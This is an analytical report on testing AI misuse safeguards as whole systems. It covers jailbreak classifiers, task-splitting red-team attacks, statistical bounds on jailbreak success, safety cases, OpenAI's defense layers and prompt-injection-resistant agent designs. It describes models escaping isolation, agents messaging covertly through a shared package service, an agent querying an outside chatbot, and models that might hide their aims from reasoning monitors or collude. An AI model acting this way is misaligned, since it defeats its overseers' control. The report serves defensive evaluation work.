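Anthropic changed its safeguards several times in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched in June with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering requests on some sensitive topics in its place. The safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts with the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls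 on the model. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks combinations.

In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The model still refused some work that could serve both research and weapons, such as virology. The change may be sensible, but test results from before August no longer describe the system people use.

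Besides classifiers, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls and offline monitoring as layers of defense. Its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with other known jailbreaks creates a materially greater risk. Anthropic takes the same general approach with its latest model, Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and approved organizations can apply for access to the same model under the name Mythos 5.2.

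OpenAI used a similar cascade in its 2025 systems. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation concerned a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that used more compute then judged the content. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. Filtering by topic is simpler, but it could miss a biology question disguised as something else. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a separate score for each type of attack.

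Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of the model and its safeguards, both separately and together. Anthropic measured how the model answers harmful requests without the extra production safeguards. The cybersecurity classifiers, tested on a set of harmful examples, scored at the top of the scale. To test the protected model, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

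Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, also spent about 74 hours trying to get the protected model, Fable 5.1, to produce exploits for publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how that kind of flaw works. These requests didn't reveal the overall goal to Fable 5.1, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it.

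Four of the ten sessions ended with a working exploit, and in each of those a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The classifiers hadn't missed anything they were designed to catch. Anthropic says the exploits took a lot of manual work, and it expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. It could test that expectation by giving the less capable model the same tasks alone, as Jones and colleagues did in their study of model combinations.

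## What a claim about the whole system must show

Trajectory Labs' testers got working exploits even though Anthropic's classifiers missed nothing that Anthropic had designed them to catch. That result is consistent with a claim that the classifiers block forbidden requests, but it might disprove a claim that Fable 5.1 can't help anyone build an exploit. A developer therefore has to state a claim exactly before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

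Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case to support a claim about a whole system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case assesses one system, whereas a company's safety framework is a policy for managing risk across all its systems.

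### What to specify

A claim about the whole system should be specific enough that someone could show it is false. "Our model resists jailbreaks" is too vague for that. A developer could instead claim that a person with $30,000, up to five accounts and no training in biology would need at least 200 hours to get detailed help with any of a listed set of weapons tasks. The claim would apply to version 3 of the model with version 7 of its safeguards, until the end of March.

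The claim should describe the harm as something a person achieves, because a claim about individual answers would leave out tasks split across several requests. It should also describe the attacker in detail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a reader can see that it doesn't cover a well-funded team of experts. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is narrow in another way, since it covers only widely available jailbreaks.

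Besides the chat window, an attacker may have several accounts, access to other companies' models or a way to tamper with training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes how one attack can help another. Planting bad examples in the training data, for instance, can make it much easier to find out later whose records the model was trained on. Attacks can also interfere with each other, as when a planted backdoor makes it harder to copy the model. A developer who doesn't test one of these routes has to exclude it from any claim about the whole system.

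The configuration covers everything that affects the result, including thresholds, the order of the safeguards and the software that connects them. A fault in that software weakened Anthropic's 2025 prototype. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes safeguards at different stages: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring and access control. Changing any of these safeguards produces a different system.

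The evidence has to come from attacks on the assembled system, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that neither separate attacks nor shared prompts can replace them. Finally, the claim should state that it no longer applies if the developer introduces a new model or lowers a threshold, or if another company releases a model that attackers could combine with this one. The last condition is easy to forget because it doesn't involve any change by the developer.

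### Guarantees that depend on conditions

Testing the whole system again after every small change is expensive. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s to verify programs that run at the same time, lets developers reuse their work on the parts. For each part, they state a property (the guarantee) and the conditions under which the part has it (the assumption). In its simplest form, with an assumption A and a guarantee G, the reasoning is:

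1. The first part makes A true, whatever its surroundings do.
2. The second part makes G true whenever A is true.
3. Therefore the two parts together make G true.

Anyone making a claim about the whole system must show that each assumption behind it holds in the finished system, which is called discharging the assumption. A universally composable protocol needs little of this work because its security proof covers any environment it might run in. An AI filter usually depends on many conditions, and often nobody has written them down.

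Take an input filter that works only on plain text. The developer puts a decoder in front of it, which converts encoded messages:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The message is plain text or uses an encoding on a list | The filter receives the message as plain text |
| Filter | The text it receives is plain | It blocks every harmful request |

Even if both guarantees hold without exception, the developer has shown only that the system blocks harmful requests in plain text or in a listed encoding. The decoder's guarantee assumes that users send nothing else, but they can send whatever they like, so a harmful request in an unlisted encoding could still reach the model.

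Closing this gap also requires showing that the model can't read anything in the original message that is missing from the text the filter checked. The decoder and the filter can both score 100% on their tests without establishing this, because neither test involves the model. Even if the claim is true at first, replacing the model can make it false while the decoder and filter still pass all their tests, because a more capable model may be able to read an encoding that its predecessor couldn't.

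The developer can meet most of the obligation by giving the model the decoded text instead of the original, and rejecting any message that the decoder can't turn into plain text. The filter and the model then read the same words. This would cause some false refusals, for instance when programmers paste in unusual data. The developer would also have to send uploaded files and web pages through the same decoder, and test the check for plain text separately.

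Circular arguments are another danger. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier relied on the input classifier to stop secret codes, which is sound if the input classifier can stop them alone. But another team might later make the input classifier less sensitive to codes, expecting the output classifier to catch any harmful answer. Each classifier's safety would then depend on the other's, and a coded exchange could get past both without contradicting either team's reasoning.

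Two parts can safely depend on each other if the argument for their correctness proceeds forward in time. If both start in a good state, and each behaves correctly at every step as long as the other behaved correctly at all earlier steps, then neither can be the first to fail. McCullough's proof for restrictive systems works in much the same way, taking messages one at a time.

With imperfect parts, the developer can add up the chances of failure. If the filter's assumption fails for a share a of harmful requests, and the filter misses a share g even though its assumption holds, then

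share of harmful requests that get through ≤ a + g

If a is 2% and g is 1%, at most 3% of attacks get through, however the two kinds of failure are related. Similarly, if two filters check the same attacks side by side and there is no evidence about the misses they share, the developer can claim only that the pair misses no more attacks than the better filter does alone.

### What a test without failures supports

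The calculation for FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants works for any number of independent attacks. If all n fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate r is the value at which (1 − r)ⁿ equals 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. One success raises the bound to about 4.7/n:

| Independent trials | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
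|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Developers may be tempted to assume that two filters fail independently, partly because this requires far fewer trials, as the table shows. A developer who runs 300 trials on each filter and sees no failures can bound each miss rate at about 1%. Multiplying these bounds gives 0.01% after only 600 trials, whereas showing this directly for the pair takes about 30,000. If the filters tend to miss the same attacks, the 29,400 trials the developer skipped might have revealed that.

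The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 100 jailbreaks, each tried on 30 requests, and each jailbreak works on nearly all requests or nearly none. The test is then little more informative than 100 independent trials, so the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grader misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, then 3,000 trials with no recorded success support a bound of about 0.13%.

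Even a correct bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the system and invents a new kind of attack. In 2025, adaptive evaluations broke most of the published jailbreak and prompt injection defenses they examined, including many that had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

Even a bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 successes if people make a million harmful attempts. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, so the developer needs an argument that connects test results to consequences.

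### A safety case for misuse

Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. An inability case is an argument that the model couldn't give much dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards keep the risk low enough. Combinations matter for inability cases too, because an attacker may use a model that can't do a harmful task alone for the difficult part and another model for the rest.

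Clymer and colleagues work through a control case in which a hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices along one path. The safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and updates every 24 hours that train the system on newly found attacks. The output classifier reads the request along with the answer, unlike the one in Anthropic's first design.

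A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfill a set of harmful requests, in any order and with any input. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Because most of the safeguards are running together, this part of the evaluation can detect combined jailbreaks and shared misses without measuring either separately. It can also detect divided tasks if the red team may use other models and the graders judge the collected answers together. Graders who scored one answer at a time could give every piece of a divided task a low mark.

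The developer tests account bans separately, since constant bans would interrupt the red team's work. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, which a different team measures, to their totals. If a red-teamer works for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts, each of which takes five hours to replace, the adjusted total is 40 + 6 × 5 = 70 hours.

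This sum assumes that the cost of an account doesn't depend on the attack. Someone who buys accounts in bulk may pay less for each, while someone who loses a promising conversation along with an account may lose more than five hours. Clymer and colleagues make the assumption visible by including a separate claim in the safety case that the ban evaluation has to be conservative. A developer could check the assumption by running a few attacks with real bans.

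An "uplift model" then converts hours of work into risk by combining a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with how long novices are willing to keep going. In a made-up example, 100 novices make an attempt each year, of whom 80 give up after 100 hours and 20 after 500. With an unprotected assistant, their chances of success are 1% and 5% respectively, so the expected number of successes is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8 a year.

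Suppose that getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours. The first group has no time left for the task. The others have 400 hours left, and if that gives them a 4% chance, the expected number of successes falls to 0.8 a year. If novices would have succeeded 0.5 times a year without any assistant, the safeguards have cut the added risk from 1.3 to 0.3 successes a year.

Publishing one universal jailbreak could undo this. Anyone could copy it, the 100 hours would shrink to almost nothing, and the expected number would return to 1.8 a year, or 0.15 a month, until the developer fixed the problem. The safety case therefore bounds the risk over the month after the safeguards suddenly stop working. A developer who can show that this risk is tolerable doesn't have to prove that the safeguards fail independently.

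The argument then depends on the hypothetical developer noticing and fixing the problem within about a month, a period that Clymer and colleagues chose only as an illustration. A jailbreak posted online will probably be discovered quickly, but one that a small group keeps to itself may not be. The developer keeps paying for reported jailbreaks, searches social media and black markets, and buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. These measures make late discovery less likely, though nobody can measure how many jailbreaks remain secret.

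The example follows *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (2025), five-step guidance from the UK AI Security Institute. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans for assessment after release, and argues that all of this is enough. This order suits a claim about a whole system because the developer defines the attacker and the harm before choosing tests. A developer could still fill the evidence step with seven separate scores, so an outside reviewer should ask which results came from the assembled system. According to Clymer and colleagues, the guidance also warns that safeguards may become less effective after release as more people attack them.

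### OpenAI's layers after two breaches

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers a wider set of dangers, including models that escape from test environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes OpenAI's four layers of defense: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behavior. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in.

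A breach in July 2026 shows why the links between layers of defense matter. OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had found a way to write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the service to exchange messages, and the models also reached the internet through it. The barrier between the agents and the barrier around them both relied on the assumption that the service would only deliver packages, so both failed once the models could use it for other things.

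In the September breach, an agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed again, but monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent.

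That description needs support, because the July barriers would also have looked separate on a diagram. OpenAI would have to show that no single configuration error, password or shared service can disable both blocks. Its tests of the assembled barriers are better evidence than the diagram. In these tests, teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to escape or reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI doesn't claim that the barriers are unbreakable.

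OpenAI has also removed the need for some assumptions by design. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. Output also stops if the central system becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds start with the order, so a claim about how quickly OpenAI can contain a breach would have to include the time it takes to notice one.

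The layers of defense OpenAI relies on change as a model moves from research to public release. Isolation matters most during training, but employees then use the model while it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. At that stage OpenAI depends more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's own behavior. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move, which makes sense because the earlier evidence was about a different configuration.

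The remaining layers, the model's own good behavior and the monitoring of its reasoning, could share a weakness. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intentions when it reasons. If training taught a model both to pursue unwanted aims and to leave them out of its written reasoning, it would weaken both layers. OpenAI tests both before release, but a developer would also need to find out whether they tend to fail in the same models.

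OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse by the public across several accounts. This addresses tasks split among accounts, but not tasks split among different companies' models. The outside parties that test OpenAI's most capable models can also try combinations of attacks.

OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how the company designs its safeguards and checks that they work. Its Safety Advisory Group uses these reports to assess the remaining risk before a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

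### How to argue for independence

A developer who wants credit for having several layers can explain why they should fail in different conditions, then test the explanation. Dung and Mai did the first part of this for seven techniques that researchers use or propose for making AI systems pursue the intended goals. They listed seven conditions that might defeat such techniques and judged which ones each technique could withstand. The table gives their verdicts on four of the techniques:

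| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Withstands | Withstands | Unclear | Withstands |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Withstands |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Fails | Fails | Withstands | Fails |
| AI systems collude | Withstands | Fails | Fails | Withstands |
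| Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Fails | Fails | Fails | Withstands |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Withstands |
| Good behavior in training carries over badly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" means only that the technique might well fail in that condition. In the first two techniques, people or AI models rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering means finding and changing patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

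Adding AI feedback to human feedback covers no additional conditions. Debate has nearly as many weaknesses as AI feedback, but it adds more to representation engineering, because it withstands the faked good behavior that could defeat representation engineering. Together, debate and representation engineering leave only the last condition uncovered. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

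They call the analysis exploratory, and some of its verdicts are debatable. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which people build up a system's abilities by splitting tasks into easier ones, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared weaknesses also treats them as equally likely, though two techniques that share one very likely weakness may be a worse pair than two that share three unlikely ones. Still, a reader can dispute each verdict separately, which isn't possible when a developer only states that the layers are diverse.

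A developer could make a similar list for misuse safeguards, with conditions such as encoded text, rare languages and divided tasks, and then measure each safeguard's miss rate in each condition. Let w_c be the share of attacks that fall under condition c, and let m₁(c) and m₂(c) be the two miss rates there. If misses are independent within each condition,

joint miss rate = Σ w_c · m₁(c) · m₂(c)

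Suppose that 10% of attacks use an encoding, and two filters each miss 80% of those and 2% of the rest. Each filter misses 9.8% of attacks overall, and 6.4% get past both. A third filter misses 5% of the encoded attacks and 10% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is almost the same, at 9.5%, but if it replaces one of the first two, only about 0.6% of attacks get past both filters.

The averages still depend on what attackers send. If they all switch to encoded attacks, the first pair misses 64% and the second 4%, so a developer should report the worst condition as well as the average. The formula still assumes that the filters miss attacks independently within each condition, which the developer has to test. The list of conditions may also leave out one that nobody thought of.

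### Agents that are secure by construction

For some harms, developers can design the system so that a forbidden event can't happen even when an attack fools a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design that protects AI agents against prompt injection. CaMeL uses two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text and extracts information from it but can't use any tools.

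If a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email, a model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Bob. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read them, but they could still change the name that the program extracts. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and ordinary software checks these records against a policy before the program sends anything.

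CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so combining several injection techniques in one email doesn't help the attacker add a step. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach. Its system, Fides, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and any result inherits the labels of the data used to produce it. An agent that has read an untrusted web page would normally lose permission to take sensitive actions. To avoid this, Fides can store the page where the agent can't read it and let a separate model answer narrow questions about it, such as whether it mentions a date. This lets the agent complete more kinds of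 tasks under the guarantee.

Both designs enforce a version of noninterference with some controlled exceptions. Both depend on every tool preserving the labels, so a shared service that agents can use as a message board would break the guarantee if data came out of it without labels. Someone also has to write policies that are strict enough to prevent leaks but not so strict that they keep interrupting the user with requests for approval.

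Some attacks fall outside the guarantee. A malicious web page can still make the agent give the user a false summary, because that requires no forbidden action. The designs also treat the user's requests as trusted, so they offer no protection against a user who asks for harmful help. CaMeL and a stack of jailbreak classifiers therefore address different threats, and a good result for one is not evidence about the other.

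### Claims about cost

Harmful explanations have no exact definition, so developers can fairly reply that defenses against them shouldn't have to meet exact guarantees and that making attacks harder is worth doing. Other industries accept such claims. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools, and the rating doesn't mean that a safe is impossible to open. In the made-up example above, 100 extra hours removed most of the added risk without stopping every attacker.

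A claim about how much effort an attack takes can be as precise as a claim about failure rates, but measurements for separate safeguards are just as hard to combine. Joux's attack on paired hash functions showed that a second defense may add little, and if the same trick beats two filters, the second may add almost nothing. The developer can learn how much effort it takes to beat both safeguards only from an attack on the two together.

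The effort may also fall on just one person. If an expert spends 200 hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 99 others, the average is two hours per person. Fast updates shorten how long a shared jailbreak works, so the claim should include the speed of repair as well as the number of hours. Hours measured with human red-teamers may also be a poor guide to the effort needed by someone with an automated attacker like the one Ma and colleagues built, which can work overnight and costs much less than an expert.

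Attackers will take the easiest route to the harm, even if it avoids the safeguard that the developer tested. If beating the classifiers takes 200 hours but dividing the task between two models takes ten, the developer should count the system as adding ten hours of work.
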